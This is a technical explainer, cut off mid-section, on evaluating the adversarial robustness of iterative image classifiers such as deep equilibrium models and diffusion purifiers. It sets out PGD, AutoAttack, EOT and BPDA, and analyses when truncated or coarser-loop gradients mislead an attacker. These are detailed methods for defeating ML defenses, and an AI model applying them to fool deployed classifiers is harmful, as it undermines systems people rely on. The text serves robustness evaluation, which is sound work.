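# Attacking iterative image classifiers through fewer steps than they run

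## Classifiers that loop, and how they are attacked

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks that compute the label in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Iterative classifiers instead repeat the same computation, or nearly the same one, many times before returning a label. Some designers chose a loop to save memory or to imitate the brain, and others because repeated processing seemed to remove the small malicious changes that fool ordinary networks. It is hard to measure whether it does, because the standard test needs the gradient of the whole loop, meaning how the output responds to each pixel, and computing that gradient takes a lot of computation. Testers therefore often compute the gradient on a shorter loop, use it to alter a picture, and then try that picture on the full loop.

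### Adversarial images and the standard attacks

An adversarial image is a picture with a change too small to matter to a person but large enough to change the label. Write $F_k(x)$ for the score that the complete classifier gives to class $k$, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $y$ for the correct label. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, count an attack as successful if it finds a perturbation $\delta$ with

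$$\arg\max_k F_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual bound is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8 levels. The attacker in these tests has "white-box" access, which means they know the weights, the loop and all its settings, but not the random numbers a randomized defense will draw.

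Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack on which most of the others build. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it that way. It usually starts from a random point within the bound and repeats

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(F(x^{(i)}), y)\right).$$

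Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label. Despite the "descent" in its name, PGD raises the loss, and the gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value to do so. Because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has left the allowed range back into it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This assumes that the attacker has the right gradient, which is in doubt when the classifier loops. In the same paper, they trained networks on PGD images, a defense called adversarial training, which is the main competitor to iterative defenses.

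PGD is also a loop, so "steps of the attack" will mean PGD's updates and "iterations" will mean the classifier's.

Testers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. Classifiers that loop are slow to run, so testers use small samples. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used 512 images. At an accuracy near 50%, that gives a standard error of about two percentage points, so a gap of one or two points between attacks tested on different samples is little evidence that one is stronger.

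A single attack can fail for reasons as simple as a badly chosen step size. To guard against this, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. The first uses the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when the network is extremely confident, so the second uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the classifier up to 5,000 times without using gradients. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and said explicitly that it was not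 the ultimate attack. Croce and other colleagues later warned that it was not designed for defenses that run their own optimization at test time.

Two further tools deal with defenses that have awkward gradients. The first is for randomness. If the defense draws fresh noise on every run, one gradient describes one run only. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients of several runs, which is legitimate because

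$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[F(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x F(t(x))],$$

where $t$ is the random transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects, and used it to print a plastic turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most viewpoints.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), handles steps that have no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass and substitutes the derivative of a simpler function on the backward pass. For example, a purifier $p$ that cleans an image before classification returns nearly what it received, so $p(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat its derivative as that of the identity function. In practice this means taking the gradient of the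 bare classifier at the point $p(x)$. The substitution worked because it changed only the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the step on the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another. This is a reason to be wary of shortened loops, since some of them also change the forward pass.

### Three families of loop

All the classifiers at issue fit, more or less loosely, the pattern

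$$z_{n+1} = f(z_n; x), \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, N-1,$$

where $z_n$ is the internal state after $n$ iterations, $f$ is the repeated computation and $x$ is the image. A final function $h$, often a single layer, turns $z_N$ into scores. The families differ in what the state is, in where the image enters, and in what it means for the loop to be finished.

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) loops until its state stops changing. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that networks which repeat one layer tend to settle, and proposed defining the output as the fixed point $z^* = f(z^*; x)$. They introduced the idea for language, and image versions followed. The model solves $f(z;x) - z = 0$ with a root-finding routine such as Broyden's method instead of simply applying $f$ repeatedly. The solver stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or it reaches its iteration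 limit. The gradient then depends only on $z^*$, so the model can compute it without storing the solver's intermediate steps. This assumes that the solver converges. Repeatedly applying $f$ is certain to converge if $f$ is contractive (each application brings any two states closer together), but Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, point out that general DEQs have no such guarantee. They found that adversarially trained DEQs need more iterations to settle and sometimes never do.

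Diffusion purification puts the loop in front of an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise a little at a time. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, first drowns the attacker's perturbation in noise,

$$z_0 = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\alpha$ falls as the noise time $t^*$ grows. A numerical solver then walks back from $t^*$ to zero in small denoising steps, each of which also injects a little fresh randomness, and the classifier labels the cleaned picture. The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images only get closer as noise accumulates, which argues for a large $t^*$. Their bound on the distance between the clean image and the purified one also grows with $t^*$, because heavy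 noise eventually erases the cat along with the attack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they mostly used $t^* = 0.1$ on a scale where 1 is pure noise, or 100 steps out of the customary 1,000. Note that the image enters this loop only once, through $z_0$.

GDMP, the "guided diffusion model for purification" that Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, put forward in the same month, changes two things. It adds a modest amount of noise, removes it, and repeats the round several times, so that whatever survives one round may still fall in the next. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) gives the original settings against PGD as four rounds of 36 denoising steps, 144 in all. The other change is the guidance. At every denoising step GDMP shifts the result by

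$$-s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x^t} D(x^t, x^t_{\mathrm{adv}}),$$

where $x^t$ is the picture under repair, $x^t_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the incoming image with noise added to the same level, $D$ is a distance (mean squared error or a negated index of structural similarity), $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step and $s$ sets the strength. It may seem odd to steer the repair towards the attacked image. The argument of Wang and colleagues is that the attacked image lies within a few levels of the clean one, so that staying near the first keeps the result near the second. They concede that too large an $s$ would bring the perturbation back. For an attacker the guidance has another consequence: the image now feeds into every iteration instead of only the first.

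Classifiers with feedback or early exits have a label available before the end. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) describes CNN-F, which gets a provisional label from an ordinary first pass. It then runs a generative network backwards from that label to produce the image features $g$ expected for it, and moves the current features towards them, $\hat h \leftarrow \hat h + \eta\,(g - \hat h)$, before predicting again. Every round yields a prediction, so an attacker can target the first or the last. Multi-exit networks are less clearly iterative, because their successive blocks are different layers rather than one repeated layer. They attach small classifiers to several blocks, as *A Panda?* (2020) describes. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) explains that an image leaves at the first exit whose confidence, usually the highest class probability,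 passes a preset threshold. A perturbation to the image can therefore change how many blocks run. Attackers can target one exit or, as in one of the tests in *NEO-KD* (2023), raise the average loss over all exits.

### Ways of shortening the loop

Attackers shorten the loop to save memory. Ordinary backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, stores the values of every iteration until the backward pass has used them, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of iterations. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports that unrolling $K$ iterations into a chain of layers takes $O(K)$ memory, while the fixed-point gradient of a DEQ takes $O(1)$. Diffusion purifiers have no fixed point, so attackers can't use that gradient against them. In Lee and Kim's tests in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), 40 gigabytes held only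 20 denoising steps, while DiffPure runs 100 and GDMP runs 144.

A defender may run 100 denoising steps when an attacker has only enough memory to backpropagate through five. The attacker then cannot compute the exact gradient through all 100 steps by plain backpropagation, so the question is what they can do with five.

One option is to run a coarser loop. The attacker goes from noise level 100 to 80, then 60, and so on to 0, so each step removes as much noise as twenty of the defender's steps. Lee and Kim call this a surrogate process. It works because a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in different numbers of steps. The resulting image differs somewhat from the defender's, but it is fully denoised.

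An early-stopped loop instead uses the five steps to follow the defender exactly, from 100 to 99 and so on down to 95. It then outputs an image almost as noisy as the one it started with.

With a truncated backward pass, the attacker runs all 100 iterations forwards but computes the gradient through only the last five. The label and the loss match the defender's, up to the random draws, but the gradient is incomplete. How much is missing depends on where the image enters the computation. Each of the last five iterations takes $x$ as a direct input in a DEQ, but none does in DiffPure. A strict truncation of DiffPure would therefore cut every path back to the pixels and make the gradient exactly zero, unless the attacker substitutes something such as the identity for the missing 95 steps in the backward pass.

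In the limiting case, the attacker ignores the loop. BPDA with the identity runs the purifier on the forward pass but ignores it on the backward pass, treating it as the identity function. A cruder attacker never runs the loop, but finds a perturbation that fools the bare classifier and hopes it will still work after purification.

Some attacks on iterative classifiers take their loss from an intermediate state, which sounds like one more item for the list. It is the early-stopped loop under another name. If the attacker applies the readout to the state after iteration $K$, the loss is

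$$L_K(x) = L(h(z_K), y), \qquad z_K = f(z_{K-1}; x),$$

and nothing that happens after iteration $K$ appears in it. The remaining $N-K$ iterations could be deleted without altering the loss or its gradient. Running them anyway costs time and tells the attacker nothing, except whether the picture works. A coarser loop with the same $K$ iterations is a different object, because its last state stands for the end of the defender's process and not for a point along the way.

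How much this matters varies by family. A DEQ that has all but settled by iteration $K$ has $z_K \approx z^*$, so stopping there loses little. A faster solver that reaches the same fixed point in fewer iterations also counts as a coarser loop, and loses even less. By contrast, the classifier behind a purifier was probably never trained on half-denoised photographs. Yang and colleagues combine the shortcuts in one of their methods. They take the state after some iteration, unroll a few more steps from it and differentiate through only those steps, which amounts to an early-stopped loop with a truncated backward pass.

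### Gradient obfuscation

Shortening the loop gives the attacker a wrong gradient, but the exact gradient may also be useless. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses designed in a way that denies attackers a useful gradient, although adversarial images still exist. They describe three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because an operation has no derivative or introduces numerical error. Stochastic gradients depend on random draws at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defense feeds a network's output back in as its input many times, because the unrolled loop is an extremely deep network.

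Iterative classifiers can suffer from all three, and the last is a natural result of iterating, because backpropagation through $N$ iterations multiplies $N$ matrices of derivatives. If each matrix shrinks the gradient by a tenth, 100 iterations leave about 0.003% of it; if each enlarges it by a tenth, the gradient grows nearly 14,000-fold. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so uniform shrinkage does no harm until the numbers round to zero. But the shrinkage is seldom uniform, and the directions that survive may not be the ones that change the label. For loops like this, Athalye and colleagues rewrote the image as the output of another function, chosen so that the loop would leave that output unchanged, and differentiated through that function rather than recommending a better derivative for the loop.

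Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Four years later, Croce and colleagues examined nine newer iterative defenses that adapt at test time and found that the reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine. They also noted that the usual remedy, BPDA with the identity, can fail against such defenses because it gets weaker when the procedure it skips has many iterations.

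These reversals are possible because one working attack is enough to break a defense. To establish a defense, the defender has to show that no attack works, and an experiment with a particular attack cannot show that. As Croce and colleagues put it, a suboptimal perturbation gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If an attack through a five-step loop leaves 70% of images correctly labelled, the true robust accuracy may be 70% or much lower, such as 10%.

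A shortened attack can only overestimate a defense's robustness, as long as the tester checks the final image on the defender's full 100-iteration loop. An image within the bound that fools the full loop is adversarial, however the attacker found it. If the defense is randomized, the tester has to repeat the run, because one unlucky draw can mislabel even a clean image. A failed attack doesn't show that the defense is sound, because the attacker may have followed a bad gradient, and the robust accuracy would be the same either way.

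## How much of the gradient survives when the loop is cut short

The error in a shortened loop's gradient depends on what the missing iterations would have contributed. For a loop that converges to a fixed point, we can derive this error in a few lines of algebra.

### The gradient as a sum over iterations

Start from the fixed-point equation $z^* = f(z^*; x)$. Nudging a pixel moves the right-hand side directly, because $f$ takes the image as an input, and also indirectly, because $f$ takes the state as an input and the state has moved. Write $B = \partial f/\partial x$ and $J = \partial f/\partial z$ for the matrices of derivatives (Jacobians) at the fixed point, and $S = dz^*/dx$ for the total sensitivity of the state to the image. Then

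$$S = JS + B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = (I-J)^{-1}B = B + JB + J^2B + J^3B + \dots$$

The last step uses the Neumann series, the matrix version of $1/(1-r) = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots$, which converges when every eigenvalue of $J$ has absolute value below 1. The term $B$ is the pixel's effect through the last iteration, $JB$ is its effect through the iteration before that, carried forward one step, and so on. A backward pass through the last $k$ iterations of a settled loop includes the first $k$ terms. To get the gradient of the loss, the attacker multiplies the transpose of the sum by $g = \partial L/\partial z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the state, which gives $\nabla_x L = S^\top g$.

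All the terms that the attacker leaves out have $J^k$ in common, so they add up to exactly $J^kS$. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, derive this for looped language models, which pass text through the same block of layers several times. They differentiate with respect to the weights instead of the input, but the formula has the same form for both, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, point out. Suppose that the norm of $J$ is at most $r < 1$, meaning that $J$ shrinks every vector to at most $r$ times its length. Then the $k$-term gradient $\hat G_k$ satisfies

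$$\|\nabla_x L - \hat G_k\| \;\le\; \|B\|\,\|g\|\,\frac{r^k}{1-r}.$$

The first $k$ terms leave out at most a fraction $r^k$ of $S$. With five terms, that bound is about 3% for $r = 0.5$ and 77% for $r = 0.95$. An attacker would need 68 terms to guarantee the same 3% when $r = 0.95$.

In practice the norm is often well above 1, and the bound is then uninformative. Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, found that one pass through the loop could stretch a vector about 14-fold in the language model Huginn and 30-fold in Parcae-1.3B, although the gradient shrank as it passed back through both models. The norm measures the most that a single iteration can stretch any vector, while the long-run shrinkage depends on the eigenvalues. If those are all below 1 in magnitude, the error still eventually falls geometrically, but possibly from a much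 higher starting point.

Merin therefore measured the loss directly, as the length of the missing part divided by the length of the full gradient. Keeping only the last four loops lost 62% of the weight gradient in Huginn, 42% in the small model Parcae-140m and 1.5% in a model that Merin had converted to loop some of its layers. Once the loop was much longer than the part kept, its total length hardly mattered. On Parcae-140m, going from 32 loops to 64 changed the lost share by at most 0.013 for any $k$ up to 8. The series predicts this for a settled loop, because the last few iterations operate on the same states however long the loop has been running. So backpropagating through five iterations out of 100 need not be worse than through five out of 50, since the loss depends on how quickly the influence of earlier iterations fades in the particular loop.

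### Why the sign matters more than the size

Losing 77% of a gradient sounds fatal, but it may do an attack no harm at all, because PGD uses only the signs. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) criticises this for throwing information away, but acknowledges that signed steps remain the preferred choice under a per-pixel bound. They have a good justification for small changes. Write $G_i$ for the true gradient at pixel value $i$. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, up to terms of order $\epsilon^2$, no change within the bound beats a signed step, which raises the loss by $\epsilon\sum_i |G_i|$. If the attacker gets some signs wrong, the rise becomes

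$$\epsilon\Big(\sum_i |G_i| \;-\; 2\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} |G_i|\Big),$$

so the step still helps as long as the wrongly signed pixels carry less than half of the total.

Some evidence suggests that attacks tolerate many wrong gradient signs. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) tested three image classifiers with an attacker that knew the signs for the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradients and guessed the rest at random. A single signed step still fooled the classifiers on about 70% of images. But random guesses are right half the time and their errors tend to cancel, whereas truncation can get the sign wrong for the same pixel at every step.

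How useful the truncated gradient is depends on how the effect of earlier states fades over the iterations. Suppose each iteration scales every part of that effect by the same factor $r$, so that $J$ is $r$ times the identity. The $k$-term gradient is then $1 - r^k$ times the full one, and for positive $r$ every sign is right even with a single term. *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified DEQ in which a single number $\theta$ replaces $J$. Keeping $m$ terms multiplies the gradient by $1 - \theta^m$, which is positive under the conditions of the theorem. But adding a term can make the gradient worse when $\theta$ is close to $-1$ and the state overshoots the fixed point at every iteration. As $\theta$ approaches $-1$, the one-term gradient approaches twice the exact gradient, which is fine for PGD, but the two-term gradient approaches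 zero because its terms sum to $1 + \theta$.

A sign flips when different parts of the state shrink at different rates. Let the state have two components, $a$ and $b$, let the loss be $a + b$, and let one pixel $x$ feed both:

$$a_{n+1} = 0.5\,a_n + 3x, \qquad b_{n+1} = 0.95\,b_n - 0.5x.$$

The loop's modes are components like these, each shrinking at its own rate. The pixel's effect has a weight of $3$ on the mode that decays quickly and $-0.5$ on the mode that decays slowly. Summing the whole series multiplies the fast mode's weight by $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ and the slow mode's by $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. The full gradient is therefore $3(2) - 0.5(20) = -4$, so the attacker should darken the pixel to raise the loss. With five terms, the multipliers are 1.94 and 4.52, and the gradient is about $+3.55$. An attacker who follows this truncated gradient brightens the pixel, which lowers the loss on the full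 loop.

| Terms kept | Gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | +2.50 |
| 3 | +3.82 |
| 5 | +3.55 |
| 10 | +1.98 |
| 17 | +0.18 |
| 18 | −0.03 |
| 50 | −3.23 |
| all | −4.00 |

The estimated gradient has the wrong sign until the attacker uses 18 terms. Up to three terms, each added term makes the estimate worse. An attacker who compared the estimates at three and five terms would see two similar positive numbers and might conclude that the gradient had settled. By Merin's measure, five terms lose 189% of this gradient, whereas the 77% above was a share of the state's sensitivity. The figure is larger here because the loss function adds the two modes, whose effects mostly cancel, so an error that was moderate for each mode is large compared with what remains. The general bound holds, but it allows an error of up to 67 here, which is too loose to determine the sign.

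It is less clear how often real loops behave like this. Merin found that the gradient in the Parcae models fades quickly over the last few loops and slowly further back, as a mixture of fast and slow modes would. But the slow part accounted for little of the weight gradient. Extrapolating from the average fade over 64 loops suggested that four loops would lose 58% of the gradient on Parcae-140m, while the measured loss was 43%. These gradients are for weights in text models, so they show that slow modes occur but not how strongly pixels would affect them in an image classifier.

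Merin also separated changes in the gradient's size from changes in its direction, which an attacker who knew only the share of the gradient lost could not do. On Parcae-140m, keeping two of 32 loops lost 65% of the gradient, and the cosine between the truncated and full gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was 0.78. The converted model lost almost the same share, 66%, when Merin slowed its loop down and kept one of eight iterations, but the cosine was 0.87 because more of the loss came from the gradient shrinking rather than turning.

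### Larger steps or fewer steps

So far the attacker has kept the end of the defender's loop. A coarser loop does something else, and a process in continuous time makes the difference easy to see. Let the state start at zero and follow

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + x$$

from time 0 to time 3. The defender approximates this with 100 steps of size $\eta = 0.03$, each replacing $z$ by $z + \eta(-z + x)$. After $m$ steps the sensitivity of the state to $x$ is $1 - (1-\eta)^m$, which for the defender is 0.952. An attacker who can afford five steps may cover the same three units of time in steps of 0.6, and gets $1 - 0.4^5 = 0.990$. If the attacker instead takes five of the defender's own steps and stops, the result is $1 - 0.97^5 = 0.141$. Backpropagating through only the last five of the 100 steps also gives 0.141, because in a linear loop the matrices $J$ and $B$ are the same at every iteration.

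All these numbers are positive, so PGD would do equally well with any of them when there is a single mode. With two modes, the gradient from the early-stopped loop can again have the wrong sign. For example, let $p$ follow $dp/dt = -1.5p + 3x$, let $q$ follow $dq/dt = -0.1q - x$, and let the loss be $p + q$.

| Loop used for the gradient | One mode | Two modes |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's 100 steps of 0.03 | 0.952 | −0.615 |
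| Five steps of 0.6 (coarser) | 0.990 | −0.661 |
| First five of the 100 steps (early-stopped) | 0.141 | +0.262 |

The two shortcuts take the same amount of compute, but the slow mode $q$ has hardly begun to act after five small steps, while five large steps give it as much time as the defender's loop does.

Large steps fail in the opposite case, when part of the process is fast. In the one-mode example, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the fixed point by $1 - \eta$. With a step size between 1 and 2, the state overshoots but still converges, and above 2 it moves further away with each step. For a process ten times as fast, $dz/dt = -10(z - x)$, the limit is 0.2 instead of 2. The defender's steps of 0.03 are well below this limit, and the true sensitivity is almost exactly 1. Five steps of 0.6 multiply the distance by $-5$ each time and give a sensitivity of 3,126. The size of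 this error would not affect PGD, but four steps of 0.75 give about $-1{,}784$, and the attacker pushes the pixel the wrong way. A coarser loop is therefore safest when its steps are small enough for the fastest mode that matters, and an early-stopped loop is safest when it runs long enough for the slowest one.

How much of the gradient survives also depends on where the image enters. Suppose $x$ is only the starting point, as in a purifier without guidance, and the state then decays according to $dz/dt = -z$. The defender's sensitivity is now $0.97^{100} = 0.048$. The coarser loop gives 0.010, which is too small by a factor of nearly five, and the early-stopped loop gives 0.859, which is about 18 times too large. A truncated backward pass gives zero. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of looped language models, also concludes that the effect of truncation depends on how information flows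 through the architecture and how many iterations are kept.

### Nonlinear loops and loops that never settle

In a real network $J$ and $B$ change from one iteration to the next. Write $J_n$ and $B_n$ for their values at the state $z_n$. If the starting state does not depend on the image, the exact sensitivity after $N$ iterations is

$$\frac{dz_N}{dx} = B_{N-1} + J_{N-1}B_{N-2} + J_{N-1}J_{N-2}B_{N-3} + \dots$$

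A truncated backward pass keeps the first $k$ of these terms and evaluates them at the correct states, so its only error comes from the terms it omits. An early-stopped loop has further errors because it uses $J_0$, $J_1$ and so on, from states that the defender's loop soon leaves, and takes the slope of the loss at the wrong state. Many networks are built from units that pass positive inputs and block negative ones. If such a unit is blocked at iteration 5 and open at iteration 100, the early-stopped gradient omits a route through which the image affects the label. A coarser loop's states correspond only approximately to the defender's, so some of its units may be open when the defender's are blocked, or blocked when the defender's are open.

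The gradient can be badly wrong even when the state has stopped changing, as a simple example from Huang, Shi and colleagues shows. Take the loop $z_{n+1} = a z_n + (1-a)x$, started from zero. When $x = 0$, the state is at its fixed point from the start and never changes. But its sensitivity to $x$ after $R$ iterations is $1 - a^R$, whereas the fixed point's sensitivity is 1. With $a = 0.95$ and five iterations, the state is exactly right but 77% of the gradient is missing.

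They also compare two ways of computing a short gradient. The attacker can backpropagate through the last few iterations as they happened, or evaluate $J$ once at the last state and reuse it for every term of the series. The two methods agree near a fixed point, but farther away either can be more accurate. Bounding the error of either method requires the states to be close to the fixed point throughout the iterations the attacker uses, and the Jacobians to vary smoothly there.

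Some loops never reach a fixed point. Yang and colleagues trained one DEQ whose relative error in the fixed-point equation stayed above 0.75 at every iteration they ran. For such a model, the formula with $(I-J)^{-1}$ describes a state that the defender never computes. If some eigenvalues of $J$ exceed 1 in size, the series diverges, and extra terms make the estimate worse. Geng and colleagues saw this in training, where later terms exploded as the eigenvalues grew and a larger $k$ led to a worse network. Backpropagating through iterations that the loop ran is safer, because from any starting state it gives the exact gradient of the loss with the earlier state held fixed. It can still miss most of the full gradient. In Ouro, a language model that runs four loops, Merin found that the gradient grows as it passes backward, so the earliest loops matter most. Keeping only two of the four loops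 lost 81% of the gradient.

Designers of looped networks have sometimes relied on the fixed-point argument for networks that don't reliably reach a fixed point. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) trains a looped network using only the first term of the series. *Less is More* (2025) objects that the network performs only four recursions before applying this one-step gradient, and has probably not reached a fixed point. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports experiments in which the fixed-point assumption fails. The one-step gradient evidently succeeded in training the network, but the fixed-point theorem can't explain that success because its premise doesn't hold.

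### When a truncated gradient still points uphill

An attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient if the inaccurate one still leads to a higher loss. The usual test is whether its inner product with the exact gradient is positive, in which case a small enough step along it raises the loss. Geng and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this. For the plain $k$-term series, and with pixels in the place of weights, it reduces to

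$$\|J^k\| < \frac{1}{\kappa^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $B$, the ratio between the most and the least that $B$ lets a direction of the state respond to the image. The intuition is that the missing terms have to be small even compared with the directions that the image barely affects. If $\kappa = 10$ and the norm of $J$ is $r$, seven terms are enough for $r = 0.5$, but $r = 0.95$ requires 90.

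Image classifiers usually can't meet this condition. It requires that changes to the image can move the state in every direction, which is impossible if the state has more dimensions than the image has pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the internal state of an image network is often larger. Then $\kappa$ is infinite and no finite $k$ qualifies, unless $J^k$ vanishes altogether. The sign-flip example is the smallest such case, with one pixel and two modes. The condition is only sufficient, so the gradient may still point uphill when it fails, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

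Geng and colleagues also damp the loop, replacing $f(z; x)$ with $\lambda f(z; x) + (1-\lambda)z$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. This leaves the fixed point unchanged, but a mode that was multiplied by $\mu$ at each iteration is now multiplied by $1 - \lambda + \lambda\mu$. Damping helps when the loop overshoots. At $\mu = -1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the new factor is zero, and a single term gives the exact gradient. But damping makes slow modes converge even more slowly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the factor of 0.95 in the sign-flip example becomes 0.975, and five terms still give a positive gradient, about $+3.39$.

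Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, reach a more optimistic result for a narrower class of loops. Their loop takes gradient-descent steps on an inner objective, and an outer variable shapes that objective, much as an image shapes the fixed point of a DEQ. If the inner objective is strongly convex (its curvature is at least some $\alpha > 0$ everywhere) and the step size is $\gamma$, they obtain the same error bound as above with $r = 1 - \gamma\alpha$. They also state a lemma that even one step of backpropagation gives a usable direction under further conditions. The inner objective must also be smooth, the outer variable must be able to move the state in every direction and must affect the loss only through the final state, and the loop must run long enough with small enough steps.

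As stated, that lemma is too strong. Let the loop minimize

$$w_1^2 - w_1w_2 + \tfrac12 w_2^2 - \lambda_1w_1 - 3\lambda_2w_2$$

over $w$, and let the outer loss be $4w_1 - w_2$. All the conditions hold. The minimum lies at $w_1 = \lambda_1 + 3\lambda_2$ and $w_2 = \lambda_1 + 6\lambda_2$, so the outer loss there is $3\lambda_1 + 6\lambda_2$ and its exact gradient is $(3, 6)$. One step of backpropagation gives $\gamma(4, -3)$. The inner product is $-6\gamma$, which is negative for every positive step size. Here $\kappa = 3$, and the condition of Geng and colleagues correctly withholds its guarantee, because one small step shrinks the slowest mode by far less than the required factor of nine. The lemma does hold in easier cases, for example when the outer variable affects all directions of the state equally.

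Shaban and colleagues got mixed results, which fits this. When they trained a network to recognise handwritten characters from one example each, the cosine between truncated and full gradients was always positive. When they tuned the similarities between image-recognition tasks built from CIFAR-100, the one-step cosine was sometimes negative. They also showed that the truncated gradient can point the wrong way if the outer variable also enters the loss by a second route that bypasses the loop, because the gradient then includes that route in full but the loop only in part. A classifier that fed the image both to its loop and directly to its readout would have this problem.

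PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so its step can lower the loss even when the truncated gradient has a positive inner product with the true one. Suppose the true gradient at three pixels is $(1, -1, -1)$ and the truncated one is $(10, 1, 1)$. Their inner product is $+8$, so a small step along the truncated gradient would raise the loss. PGD instead moves all three pixels up by the same amount, which lowers it. If only a few large entries of an estimate are trustworthy, an attacker might do better to change only those pixels.

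The best evidence that truncated gradients are good enough comes from training. Geng and colleagues trained a DEQ on CIFAR-10 with five damped steps of backpropagation and reached 95.0% accuracy, against 93.8% with the exact method. In the CIFAR-100 experiment of Shaban and colleagues, one step gave 34.4% and full backpropagation 34.7%, despite the negative cosines. But training changes the loop, whereas an attacker faces one with fixed weights. Merin found that the lost share of the gradient fell during 300 steps of further training on three of four models, including under truncated training, so the network can become easier to differentiate as it learns. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) adds that the bias enters every update, and the same is true of PGD. Averaging over more runs, as EOT does, removes noise but not this bias, and taking more attack steps can carry the image further in the wrong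 direction.

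## The case for attacking a coarser loop than the defender runs

A truncated backward pass gives no gradient against an unguided diffusion purifier, so an attacker who can't store all 100 denoising steps has to change the forward pass as well. Lee and Kim used a coarser loop, which they call the surrogate process, and found two well-known purifiers to be far weaker than they had appeared in earlier tests.

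### How the surrogate process works

For each update against DiffPure, the attacker adds as much noise to the current picture as the defender would, up to noise time 0.1, and then removes it in 20 steps of 0.005, whereas the defender takes 100 steps of 0.001. The classifier labels the result, and the attacker backpropagates through the classifier, the 20 steps and the noising to get a gradient. The attacker averages the gradients of 20 such runs (EOT) and makes a PGD update with a step size of 0.007. After 200 updates, the tester runs the finished picture through the defender's full 100 steps and records the label.

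The coarser loop saves time as well as memory. Each picture needs 200 × 20 = 4,000 gradients, and each gradient needs a run of the whole loop. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, calculated that an attack through all 100 steps calls the denoising network 400,000 times per picture. An attack through 20 steps calls it 80,000 times, which is still slow. Lee and Kim put one experiment with 30 steps at almost ten days on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

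The method relies on a property of diffusion models. Let $u_t$ be the picture at noise level $t$, and let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the network's estimate of the noise in it. From these the sampler (the rule for taking a denoising step) guesses the clean picture $\hat x$, and then mixes noise back in to reach any lower level $s$:

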